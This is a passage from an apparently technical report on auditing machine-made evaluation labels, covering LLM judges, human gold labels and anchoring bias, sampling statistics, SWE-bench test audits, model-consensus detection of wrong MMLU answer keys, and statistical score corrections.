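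The argument is weaker for information, because a builder can copy the way an evaluator makes its labels without knowing what the labels are. Crucible's own nuggets overlapped with the human ones, but giving it the actual human list still raised its coverage of them by about half. Some information is not available to the system at all. For example, a car that is still on the road can't use the later part of its drive, which is available only once the drive has been recorded.

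How much secrecy helps depends on who wrote the labels:

| Source of the labels | Old queries with published labels | New queries with secret labels |
|---|---|---|
| A model that builders can run | Builders can copy the labels or run the model | Builders can still run the model and get similar labels |
| People | A system can memorise the labels | A system can only try to predict what people will decide |

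If UMBRELA supplies the labels, keeping them secret or using fresh queries does little, because a system can apply UMBRELA to each new query as it arrives. Keeping the model and prompt secret would make this harder, but uwc1 shows that an approximation of UMBRELA can be enough.

Dietz regards human judgement as the exception because nobody can build it into a system as a reusable part. That holds only for future judgements, since TREC publishes its past human labels for reuse and builders can train on them. Training can improve a system's real performance on new queries if the system learns what people generally find useful. But if it memorises the grades for particular passages, its score on the old queries is inflated, even though people wrote every label. Human labels therefore protect a test best when people make them after the systems are finished and the organisers keep them secret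 until scoring is over.

TREC has started to organise checks of model judges along these lines. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which model judges score new systems before the systems' developers could have trained on the human labels. The organisers hide the names of the teams and keep the human labels secret during the evaluation and for some time afterwards. They can also store each judge as runnable software and test it again on later systems. One of their measures gives extra weight to the order of the best systems, which UMBRELA had trouble ranking correctly.

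In the first results, two open models used UMBRELA's prompt to grade whole written answers. On the track for retrieval-augmented generation, where systems search for documents before writing an answer, their tau with the official ranking was 0.49 and 0.51, but only 0.21 and 0.33 on the measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking. These figures aren't directly comparable with UMBRELA's 0.89, because the task was different and the models were not GPT-4o.

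The judges seemed to do better on RAGTIME, with a tau of 0.67 to 0.69 for nugget coverage, but these figures are weaker evidence of agreement with people because a Llama model had helped to produce the official scores. The Llama judge beat the Qwen judge on this track but lost to it on the other, which Farzi and colleagues say is unsurprising given the shared model family.

Dietz also recommends testing a judge against kinds of system that developers have not yet built. Researchers can take existing runs, add the judge as a component, as Clarke and Dietz did, and have people label the results. If the judge's ranking differs from the one based on human labels, the researchers learn of the weakness before such systems become common. Both remedies need a steady supply of new human labels, which are expensive. In 2024, TREC's assessors labelled complete pools for only 27 of the 301 queries.

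## Human gold labels and the design of an audit

A human label counts as gold only if qualified people first judge the item independently, using written criteria, and have a way to settle disagreements. They also need to record which items have no single right answer.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a review with most of these features. The company asked 93 developers experienced in Python to judge which tasks in a programming benchmark were fair. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that the company's own engineers had labelled carefully. A written rubric set out four levels of severity for each kind of fault, and three developers labelled each task separately. The company then published all the labels.

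Separate first judgments matter because they let the other annotators outvote one person's mistake. If three people are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no items and err independently, their majority vote is right 97% of the time, compared with 90% if two of them copy the third.

The best way to settle disagreements depends on what the labels are for. OpenAI kept the most severe of the three ratings, so one developer's objection was enough to discard a task. This is sensible for building a clean test set, because losing a few good tasks does little harm, but it would be a poor way to estimate how many tasks are faulty. If each developer independently objects to 10% of good tasks by mistake, at least one of the three will object to about 27% of them. The review flagged 61.1% of tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions, which is probably too high for this reason.

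Annotators sometimes disagree because an item has more than one reasonable answer. Using the majority vote as the gold label then marks systems wrong for giving another reasonable answer. It is better to keep the individual labels, mark the item as open, and either accept several answers or leave the item out of the score and report how many were excluded.

### When annotators see the model's label first

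People who see a model's label tend to defer to it (see the third section), which psychologists call anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, five people read each of 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, and chose from 20 labels such as "not wanting to get the virus". A label counted if at least three of the five chose it.

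Schroeder and colleagues had one group work unaided and showed other groups labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B. The unaided group chose 40% of GPT-4's labels, while the groups that saw them chose 81 to 87%. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent this increase. The researchers then used each group's labels as the gold standard for scoring the models.

| Labels used as gold | GPT-4's F1 | Llama's F1 |
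|---|---|---|
| From people working unaided | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| From people who saw that model's suggestions | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The models' answers were the same in both rows. Only the human labels had changed.

High agreement among annotators would not have revealed the problem, because the share of GPT-4's labels that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted those labels in advance. The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about the conversations. People found four excerpts in which someone had based a decision on data when they worked unaided, and 19 when they saw GPT-4's suggestions.

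Model suggestions can influence experts too. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy specialists to assign topics to interviews about AI policy in India. The specialists chose 44.0% of the model's topics when they worked unaided and 71.4% when they could see the model's suggestions. They also worked more than twice as fast with them, whereas the crowdworkers did not speed up. These figures are rough because they come from only four people and four documents.

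Some of the extra agreement may be real improvement, because a suggestion can remind people of a label they had overlooked. Neither study had a separate gold standard to measure how much. But the effect is a serious problem for an audit, whose purpose is to find the model's mistakes. If a model mislabels 10% of items and reviewers who see its labels accept half of the wrong ones, the audit will report an error rate of 5%.

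Reviewers should record a judgment before they see any machine label. They can look at the model's answer and reasons afterwards, and change their minds if they missed something, as long as they record both judgments.

### Drawing the sample and choosing its size

An audit of machine-made labels can follow these steps:

1. Draw a random sample from all the items that count towards the score.
2. Remove the machine labels and the names of the evaluated systems, and shuffle the outputs.
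3. Have at least two qualified people label each item separately, then settle their disagreements.
4. Compare the results with the machine labels, and calculate error rates for each class and each system.
5. Report an interval with every rate.

Hiding the systems' names stops a reviewer from judging a well-known model more leniently in unclear cases. The audit needs separate error rates for each class and system because a grader can be accurate overall and still miss most cases of a rare class or favour one system.

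These separate rates can be much less certain than the overall one. If a sample of 300 outputs has 30 harmful and 270 safe ones, and a grader labels 90% of each group correctly, the 95% interval for its specificity runs from about 86% to 93%. The interval for its sensitivity is wider, from about 74% to 97%, because only 30 of the outputs are harmful.

Even a sample with no errors leaves some uncertainty. If a share e of all the labels is wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones is (1 − e)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when e is about 1%, so a sample of 300 with no errors puts the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. For other sample sizes, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of labels checked, which gives 3% for 100 labels and 0.1% for 3,000.

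The limit rises quickly once reviewers find errors:

| Wrong labels found in 300 | Error rate in the sample | Upper limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |

A sample of 300 labels gives about as precise an estimate for a dataset of 5 million items as for one of 50,000. The number of groups that share the sample matters a lot. If the 300 outputs come equally from ten systems, each system has only 30, and an audit that finds no errors can only put each system's error rate below about 10%.

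The calculation also assumes that the items are independent and that reviewers notice every error. Three hundred questions generated from 30 templates may contain little more information than 30 questions. If reviewers overlook a third of wrong labels, finding no errors in a sample of 300 is compatible with an error rate of about 1.5%.

### The alternative annotator test

Often there are no gold labels, only several ordinary annotators who sometimes disagree, and a researcher wants to know whether a model could do their job. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a test for this situation. At least three people label the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 items, and the model labels it too. The test then works as follows:

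1. Leave out one person, Anna for example.
2. For each item, work out what share of the remaining people agree with the model and what share agree with Anna. Whoever has the higher share wins the item, and a tie counts as a win for both.
3. Calculate the share of items that the model wins and the share that Anna wins.
4. Subtract an allowance, ε, from Anna's share, because human labels cost more. The suggested value is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
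5. Use a t-test to check whether the model's share is higher than Anna's reduced share by more than chance would explain.
6. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose three experts label 100 items. When Anna, one of them, is left out, she and the model tie on 65 items, the model does better on 15 and Anna does better on 20. Ties count for both, so the model's share is 80% and Anna's is 85%. The allowance for experts reduces Anna's share to 65%. The model's lead of 15 points is then too large to put down to chance, so the model beats her. The allowance for crowdworkers would reduce Anna's share only to 75%, and a lead of 5 points could easily be due to chance.

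A pass therefore supports using the model instead of hiring another annotator of the same kind for the same task. It doesn't show that the model is as good as a person, since the model in this example agreed with the others less often than Anna did. It also doesn't show that the model's labels are correct, because if the annotators share a misunderstanding, a model that makes the same errors will do well. The labels are not a substitute for gold labels, because the test compares the model with one person at a time, and a panel's settled judgment is usually more accurate than any one member's.

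Results can also differ between parts of the same task. Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of these at least one model passed with at least one version of the prompt. When the models rated pictures of skin lesions, they all passed on features involving colour but struggled with features involving shape. On a set of news summaries, a small Mistral model passed for factual consistency but not for the other three qualities. People had given 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency, and Mistral was the only model that gave top scores about as often. A model can pass by giving mostly top scores, even if it can't identify the few bad summaries.

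The test also pools all the items, so a grader that favours its own model family could pass. A researcher who wants to rank systems still has to check the errors on each system separately. Weak human annotators make the test easier to pass, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed with each other.

The test can't be used in the many projects where different people label different items. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, offer a version that needs at least three human labels per item, which can come from anyone. It repeatedly draws a panel of labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and measures how much the panel's agreement changes. By default, the model passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%, after allowing for chance. About 100 items are often enough, but the result means little unless people agree at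 least moderately better than chance.

Omar and colleagues tried this on 201 pairs of a model and a dataset. The model passed in 35% of them with a standard prompt, and in 47% with the best of five prompting methods. Some of that increase may be luck, since trying five methods gives a model five chances to pass. Either way, a researcher can't assume that a good model will pass on a new task.

### Software tests as labels

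Several large audits of the programming benchmark SWE-bench show how much an audit's findings depend on which items reviewers look at. Each task comes from a real change to an open-source project. The evaluated system gets the code as it was before the change and a user's description of the problem, and has to write a solution. Hidden tests then label the solution as correct or incorrect. Some check that it fixes the problem, and others check that it hasn't broken anything else.

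The project's developers wrote these tests to check their own change and had no reason to allow for other solutions, so the tests can be too strict or too lenient.

A task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, has an overly strict test. A user had reported that an option called "copy" did nothing. OpenAI explains that the hidden test requires a warning that the option will be removed. The warning must use the exact words the developers chose after a discussion the system can't see, so a system could make the option work and still fail.

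In one task, the system has to change how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The hidden test has low coverage because it tries only one password, "secret". In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found 25 solutions that passed this test but would fail on a password stored as a number.

It is debatable whether those 25 solutions are wrong, because the task, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. Reviewers might disagree about whether a test for numeric passwords is necessary or too strict. Written criteria have to settle such cases in advance, or the audit will partly measure the reviewers' taste.

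### Three audits by OpenAI

OpenAI has reviewed SWE-bench or its successors three times. Each review chose its tasks differently.

| Date | Benchmark | Tasks reviewed | Basis for choosing them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | SWE-bench | 1,699 | Random | 68.3% discarded |
| February 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | A model often failed them | 59.4% seriously flawed |
| July 2026 | SWE-Bench Pro | 286 of 731 | An automated filter flagged them | 200 broken according to agents, 249 according to engineers |

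The 2024 review produced SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks chosen from those that passed. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set and 16% on the original. The score also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the review removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

This was the only one of the three reviews to start from a random sample, but it had no rating scale for tests that accept bad solutions. The developers rated whether the description was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions, but they could mention overly lenient tests only in a box for other problems.

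For the February 2026 audit (see the fourth section), OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on each task in the set and picked the 138 that it did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every fault they reported. In 35.5% of these tasks, the tests required particular details of the code. In another 18.8%, they checked for things that the description left out. One task from the mathematics library SymPy described one problem, but its tests covered three.

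All these faults remained after three developers reviewed each task in 2024. But the 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, and this audit didn't cover the other 362. The choice of tasks also made low-coverage tests hard to find. If a test accepts almost anything, o3 will usually pass it, so the task won't be among the 138.

By July 2026, OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and was auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a filter that examined each task's instructions, its tests and some models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Two reviews of the flagged tasks followed. In one, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task and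 found 249 broken.

The engineers formed their own view of each task before reading the filter's analysis, which is good practice, but they assigned their final labels after reading it. The two reviews overlapped on the type of fault in 74% of cases, and some of that agreement may come from the engineers having read the analysis.

The reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69) and the agents in only 4.1% (about 30). Such tests can let incorrect solutions pass, so the agents were worst at finding the faults that make systems look better than they are.

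OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI did not publish its labels for individual tasks. Without them, outsiders can't check the decisions or rescore systems on the sound tasks, as they could after the 2024 review. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail showing what reviewers removed, which hidden requirements remain and how systems score on any cleaner subset.

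### Errors that a review of failures misses

People tend to look for bad labels where a system has failed, because failures are surprising or harmful. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a corrected version of the benchmark, began with 119 tasks that people had publicly reported as faulty. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), the corrected version revised 102 of these tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too strict. Developers have much less reason to report a test that their system passed too easily.

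Those tests are common, though. SWE-bench normally runs only the test files that the original developers changed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all of each project's tests on solutions that SWE-bench Verified had accepted from three tools. On average, 7.8% of the accepted solutions failed, which lowered the tools' scores by 4.5 percentage points.

Yu and colleagues found a larger problem when they had language models write additional tests. These tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 accepted solutions from the 30 leading systems, or about 20%. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. The new tests are also machine-made labels, so some may be too strict, although the method tries to loosen tests that depend on details of the original solution. The 7.8% figure is harder to dispute because the projects' own developers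 wrote the tests behind it.

Lenient tests may disturb rankings more than strict ones. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, studied a benchmark in which some tests require a name or file path that the instructions never give. Parts of the code with such a test failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. Removing the affected tests barely changed the ranking, even though those tests favoured systems that reproduced the original names. A possible explanation is that a hidden requirement makes nearly every system fail, whereas a lenient test mainly helps systems that produce incomplete solutions. This is tentative because the two studies used different benchmarks.

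Correcting the labels only of solutions that the tests rejected can make a score less accurate. Suppose a system attempts 1,000 tasks and the tests accept 700 of its solutions. Of these, 70 are wrong, and 60 of the 300 rejected solutions are right. The tests give a score of 70%, and the true score is 69%. Correcting only the rejected solutions would raise the score to 76%.

| | Solutions counted as correct | Score |
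|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 700 | 70% |
| After correcting the failures only | 760 | 76% |
| After correcting all the labels | 690 | 69% |

The original errors nearly cancelled out, leaving the score 1 point too high. Reviewing the failures removed the errors that hurt the system but left the ones that helped it, which made the score 7 points too high.

### Weighting flagged and unflagged items

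Flags from failures, complaints or disagreement among models are still useful because they show reviewers where wrong labels are likely to be. Auditors can use them safely if they also have a random sample of the unflagged items reviewed. Reviewers should see both kinds mixed, without knowing which items were flagged, or they may expect a fault in every flagged item. For software tests, reviewers should also read some of the solutions that passed.

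The two samples need different weights because each flagged item has a higher chance of being reviewed. Each group's error rate should count in proportion to the group's size in the full dataset:

overall error rate = share flagged × error rate among flagged + share unflagged × error rate among unflagged

Here is an example with 10,000 labels, of which a filter has flagged 1,000.

| | Labels in the dataset | Labels reviewed | Wrong labels found | Error rate | Estimated wrong labels in the dataset |
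|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 30% | 300 |
| Unflagged | 9,000 | 300 | 6 | 2% | 180 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 66 | 4.8% | 480 |

Without weights, the audit would give an error rate of 13.2% (66 of 500 labels). Unflagged labels are rarely wrong, but there are so many of them that an audit of the flagged labels alone would miss an estimated 180 of the 480 errors.

The standard error of the overall rate combines the uncertainty from both samples. If W is a group's share of the dataset, e its error rate and n the number of labels reviewed, then

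standard error = √(W₁² × e₁(1 − e₁)/n₁ + W₂² × e₂(1 − e₂)/n₂)

In the example, the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 3.2% to 6.4%. The unflagged sample accounts for more than four fifths of the variance (the quantity under the square root), so extra human labels would help most there. The same weights apply if researchers later use the sample to correct a score.

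For example, OpenAI's estimate that 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken in effect treats all 445 tasks its filter didn't flag as sound. A later version of the benchmark gives reason to doubt that. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) flagged 200 tasks in two audits but ended up repairing or removing 480 of the 731. OpenAI's filter had flagged only 286, so it had passed at least 194 of the tasks that were changed. Not all of these were broken in OpenAI's sense, since some of the repairs dealt with instructions that gave away part of the solution.

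Engineers could have estimated how many of the 445 unflagged tasks were broken by reviewing a random sample. If they had reviewed 100 and found 8 broken, the estimate for all 445 would be about 36. Adding the 249 broken tasks among those flagged would make 285, or 39% of the benchmark, with a 95% interval of roughly 37% to 43%. If they had found none in the sample, up to about 13 of the 445 could still be broken, and the engineers' figure of 34% would rise to 36% at most.

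## Using models to find wrong labels

An audit of a random sample estimates how many labels are wrong, but it finds only a few of them. If 20 of a test's 1,000 answer keys are wrong, people who check 100 keys at random will find about two. Models can help people choose which keys to check:

1. Several models, preferably from different companies, answer every question without seeing the key.
2. A program flags each question on which all the models give the same answer and the key has a different one.
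3. People review the flagged questions and decide which answer is right.

Using models to find wrong labels is risky because they are often the same models the test is meant to evaluate. They are marked wrong on every question they flag, so changing the answer key to match their answers raises their scores. If the models share a misconception and nobody checks the flag properly, the change replaces a right answer with their mistake.

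Models choosing the same answer against the key is much stronger evidence of a faulty label than models simply getting the question wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions. According to the key, all 37 were wrong on 160 of them. At least 36 chose the same option against the key on only seven questions, and six of those had a wrong key or more than one right option.

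### Twelve models against the MMLU key

In a preprint of 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tried the method on 5,406 MMLU questions, using four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All twelve models disagreed with the answer key on 69 questions, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026).

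| Result of the review | Questions |
|---|---|
| Key wrong, models right | 61 |
| Key wrong, a different option right | 1 |
| Key wrong, no option fully right | 1 |
| Unresolved | 6 |

One of the 69 questions asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports an entertainment system from China. According to the answer key, both fall. The models all answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. That is the standard answer in economics, because the purchase adds as much to consumer spending as it subtracts from net exports.

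Even if the key turns out to be right in all six unresolved cases, 91% of the flags identified real errors. MMLU-Redux, an earlier project in which people re-annotated MMLU questions by hand, had already corrected 34 of the confirmed errors, so about half of them don't depend on the new review. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which introduced MMLU-Redux, estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error, rising to 57% in virology. Some errors were copying mistakes, where the source gave the answer as B and MMLU recorded C. The estimate also includes badly written questions, so it is higher than the share of wrong keys alone.

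The flags were reliable but missed most of the wrong keys. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 of the keys in Yue and Vance's comparison, and the twelve models unanimously rejected only 34 of these. The other 51, or 60%, would have stayed in the test.

Unanimity is a demanding rule, since a single dissenting model prevents a flag. If each of twelve models independently gave the right answer to 93% of the questions with wrong keys, all twelve would do so on only 42% of them. A model might dissent because it made an unrelated mistake, or because it had memorised the wrong key.

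The two reviews together found 114 wrong keys, 85 from MMLU-Redux and 29 new ones. The real total is probably higher. The models flagged 40% of the 85 known errors. If they flagged the same share of all wrong keys, the 63 confirmed errors among their flags imply about 158 in total, or 2.9% of the questions. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, from the overlap between two rounds of trapping. The estimate assumes that the errors the annotators missed were no harder for the models to detect than the ones the annotators found. If they were harder, the total is higher than 158.

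### When unanimous answers are wrong

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, October 2026) seems to point the other way. It examines a system that answers a medical question eight times and treats agreement as a sign that the answer is right. All eight answers came from one small model, Qwen3-8B, so "unanimous" here means that the model agreed with itself. The last column is the product of the two before it.

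| Test | Questions with a unanimous answer | Unanimous answers that were wrong | Unanimously wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% | 8% |
| MMLU-Pro (medicine) | 59% | 17.7% | 10% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% | 12% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% | 23% |

MedXpertQA is the hardest of the four, with expert-level questions. Results also depend on the model. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical reasoning model of similar size, was wrong in 6.2% of its unanimous answers on MedQA.

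Wang and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the key. Yue and Vance would have flagged the same answers for review, and the key may be wrong in some of those cases. Errors in the key probably explain few of the 100 unanimous errors on MedQA, though. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) compared twelve models on the 1,273 MedQA test questions and found only 12 that every model got wrong.

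Larger models have this problem too. Kaihua Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) analysed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. In 77% of the runs, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and in 48% of those runs the most common answer was wrong.

Challenging the model helps a little. When Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B documents that might contradict its unanimous answer, it dropped 14.0 to 26.5% of the wrong answers, depending on the test, and 3.3 to 5.5% of the right ones.

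Using different models removes some of these errors, but models from different companies can still learn the same mistake (see the fifth section). *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested this with 59 questions, most of them about EU laws, whose answers had changed when officials corrected an error in the published text. Five models answered without access to the documents. On three questions, all five gave the old answer. For example, they said that a safety test for plastics in contact with food was optional, but the corrected law makes it mandatory. Flagging a label when every model disagrees with it would therefore have wrongly flagged the correct answers to these three questions. On six other questions, all five models gave the corrected answer, so the same method would have caught labels based on the old text.

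### How many flags are real?

Bayes' rule reconciles these findings. Let w be the share of keys that are wrong, c the share of wrong keys that the models unanimously oppose, and f the share of sound keys that they unanimously oppose. Then

share of flags that are real = w·c / (w·c + (1 − w)·f)

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, 20 of which have wrong keys, and the models all agree on a different answer for 8 of those 20. The result depends heavily on how often the models also agree on a wrong answer to one of the 980 correctly keyed items. The last column shows what would happen if a program replaced the key with the models' answer wherever they all agree on a different one, assuming that they are right about the 8.

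| Unanimous error on sound items | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real | Wrong keys after automatic correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 1 | 89% | 13 |
| 1% | 8 | 10 | 44% | 22 |
| 10% | 8 | 98 | 8% | 110 |

Yue and Vance's result is close to the top row. Their models caught 40% of the known errors, and the six unresolved flags imply that the models were unanimously wrong on at most about 0.1% of the sound questions. Qwen3-8B's result on medical questions is much closer to the bottom row. Strong models from three companies rarely made the same mistake on MMLU, but a small model often repeated its own mistakes on specialist questions.

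Flags are still useful in the bottom row if people check them. About 8% of the flagged keys are wrong, compared with 2% of all keys, so reviewers would find errors roughly four times as fast as in a random sample. Without that check, the test would end up with more than five times as many wrong keys as it started with. A researcher using new models or a new test can't know in advance which row applies, so it makes sense to have people review a random batch of flags first.

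*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, October 2026) reports a suitably cautious audit of MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about pictures. The audit used saved answers from InternVL3-8B, Ristretto-3B and GPT-5 nano. On 134 questions, every model whose answer the software could read chose the same option, which differed from the answer key. On 17 of these, the software could read only two models' answers.

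Degtiarev and colleagues call these questions candidates for human review and don't count them as errors. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64 to 74% of the time, compared with 26 to 27% when the researchers shuffled the answers between questions. The flags were most common on questions about fine visual detail. The labels may be worse there, or the models may misread the same details.

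The flagged share, 8.9%, is similar to the error rate another team found using new human labels. That is encouraging, but the two methods may have identified different questions as faulty.

### A single model checks medical answer keys

In November 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal published an audit that used one model as a reviewer instead of counting votes. The twelve models they evaluated had answered 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5, which was not one of the twelve, reviewed the answer keys for 612 of these questions. It saw the question, the options and the key, but not the models' answers, and it chose its own answer before rating the key.

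A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, then re-examined the 136 keys that Claude had flagged. It upheld 125 of the flags.

| Questions | Reviewed | Flags upheld | Wrong key | Outdated key | Another answer equally good | Ambiguous or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models missed | 107 | 65 | 18 | 1 | 22 | 24 |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 39 |
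| All twelve answered correctly (random sample) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only 22 of the 125 keys were plainly wrong. Most of the other questions had no single right answer, so a new key wouldn't fix them.

The audit also gives a rough check on flagging by a looser majority. On 94 of the 107 questions that every model missed, at least eight models chose the same answer. The reviewers upheld a flag on 59 of the 94, but the second reviewer's own answer matched the models' answer on only 45. Automatically adopting the majority's answer would have been a poor way to correct these keys, even as judged by another model.

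Removing all 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points but didn't change the models' ranking, except to break a tie between two DeepSeek models. The ranking changed so little partly because every model had missed 65 of the 125 questions, so those questions had lowered all the scores equally.

Hiding the models' answers prevented Claude from following the majority or favouring one company's system. The researchers also shuffled the three groups of questions together, so Claude couldn't expect a fault just because many models had failed. The 60 questions without flags are good evidence that it wasn't rejecting keys indiscriminately.

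Blinding does not protect against a shared misconception. If Claude had learned the same outdated medical advice as the evaluated models, it could reject a correct key even without seeing their answers. Claude also saw the key while choosing its own answer, which may have led it to accept some wrong keys.

The second reviewer protects against careless flags, and it rejected 11. But it checked only flagged keys, so it could not find errors that Claude had missed. The audit relied on models throughout, so a mistake that both reviewers made would pass both stages. Nananukul and Kejriwal released the flagged questions and the reviewers' reasons so that clinicians can check them.

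### Rescoring the models that found the errors

Corrections to a test can greatly change a model's rank. The Stanford AI Lab reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place on GSM8K after the test's faulty questions were revised. It therefore matters whether the evaluated models influenced the new answer key.

If a question is flagged only when all the models agree on an answer that differs from the key, correcting the key can't change how those models rank against each other. Yue and Vance's twelve models all gave the right answer to the same 61 wrongly keyed questions, so the new keys would raise each model's score by 61 out of 5,406, or 1.1 percentage points. But a false correction could lower the score of a model outside the group. If a stronger thirteenth model correctly answers a question that the other twelve all get wrong in the same way, and their answer becomes the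 key, each of the twelve gains a point and the stronger model loses one. With a majority rule, a model within the group can also lose a point this way.

Flagging also misses wrong answer keys that match the models' answers, much as the AI agents on SWE-Bench Pro found fewer overly lenient tests than engineers did. Correcting only the flagged keys can therefore make scores too high, as can correcting only a system's failures (see the previous section).

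Researchers can fairly rescore models with a key those models helped correct if the models only influenced which questions people reviewed, and people decided the answers independently. The audit rules from the previous section also apply here, so reviewers should answer each question before they see any existing answer, and should also review a random sample of the unflagged questions. When they compare the key's answer with the models' answer, they shouldn't know which is which, and they should use outside evidence where possible. Researchers should decide how to treat ambiguous questions before seeing the effect on the scores, and publish the scores under both the old and the new key.

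*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) followed part of this procedure for 73 multiple-choice questions from statistics exams. It flagged questions that at most one model had answered correctly. People checked these against the original exam materials and corrected two answer keys before scoring the models. The exam materials were independent evidence, but nobody used them to look for wrong keys that the models had matched.

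If people have reviewed only the flagged questions, researchers can still use the corrected key to compare the models that voted unanimously, but those models' absolute scores may be too high. For a close comparison with other models, researchers can repeat the flagging, leaving out one company's models each time. If the ranking depends on whose models took part, they need to review more of the unflagged questions before relying on the ranking.

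If only models have reviewed the flags, the new answer key should be used to check the original result, not replace it. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) did this in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, which compares two ways of getting an answer from a model's unfinished reasoning. One method led by 4.1 percentage points on the full set of questions, and by 4.4 points after they removed 140 questions with suspicious labels. Their conclusion therefore didn't depend on those questions, or on the models being right about them.

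## Correcting a score with a small set of gold labels

Suppose a grader passes 78% of a system's answers to 2,000 questions. People and the grader then both mark the system's answers to 200 other questions, drawn at random from the same pool. These 200 answers are the calibration set.

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 133 | 7 | 140 |
| People fail | 19 | 41 | 60 |
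| Total | 152 | 48 | 200 |

The researcher now has two estimates of the system's true score, which a statistical correction combines. The grader's 78% comes from 2,000 answers, so its standard error is only 0.9 percentage points, but the grader is clearly too lenient. The human markers' 70% has no such bias if their marks are right, but it comes from only 200 answers, so its standard error is 3.2 points.

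### Three corrections

The oldest correction solves the measured-score formula from the fourth section for the true score. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / J

Here p is the grader's pass rate on the 2,000 answers, 0.78. In the calibration set, the grader's sensitivity is 133/140, or 0.95, and its specificity is 41/60, or 0.683, so J is 0.633. The corrected score is (0.78 + 0.683 − 1) / 0.633, or 73.2%.

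The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the grader has the same error rates on the 2,000 answers as on the calibration set. The share of right answers can differ between the two sets, so a researcher could add extra wrong answers to the calibration set to measure specificity better.

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, subtracts the grader's average error instead:

θ = p − (p_cal − g)

In the calibration set, p_cal is the grader's pass rate and g is the pass rate from human labels. The grader's rate was 6 points too high, so the corrected score is 78 − 6 = 72%.

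PPI assumes that the calibration set is a random sample of the outputs the researcher wants to score. It needs no assumption about the grader, because the grader's bias affects p and p_cal equally, on average, and cancels out. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests a related method with deliberately bad graders, including a panel whose members all failed on the same 8% of items. The method's estimates remained valid because they relied on random human audits, so bad graders can only make them less precise.

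PPI++ adds a weight, λ, to the machine labels:

θ = g + λ(p − p_cal)

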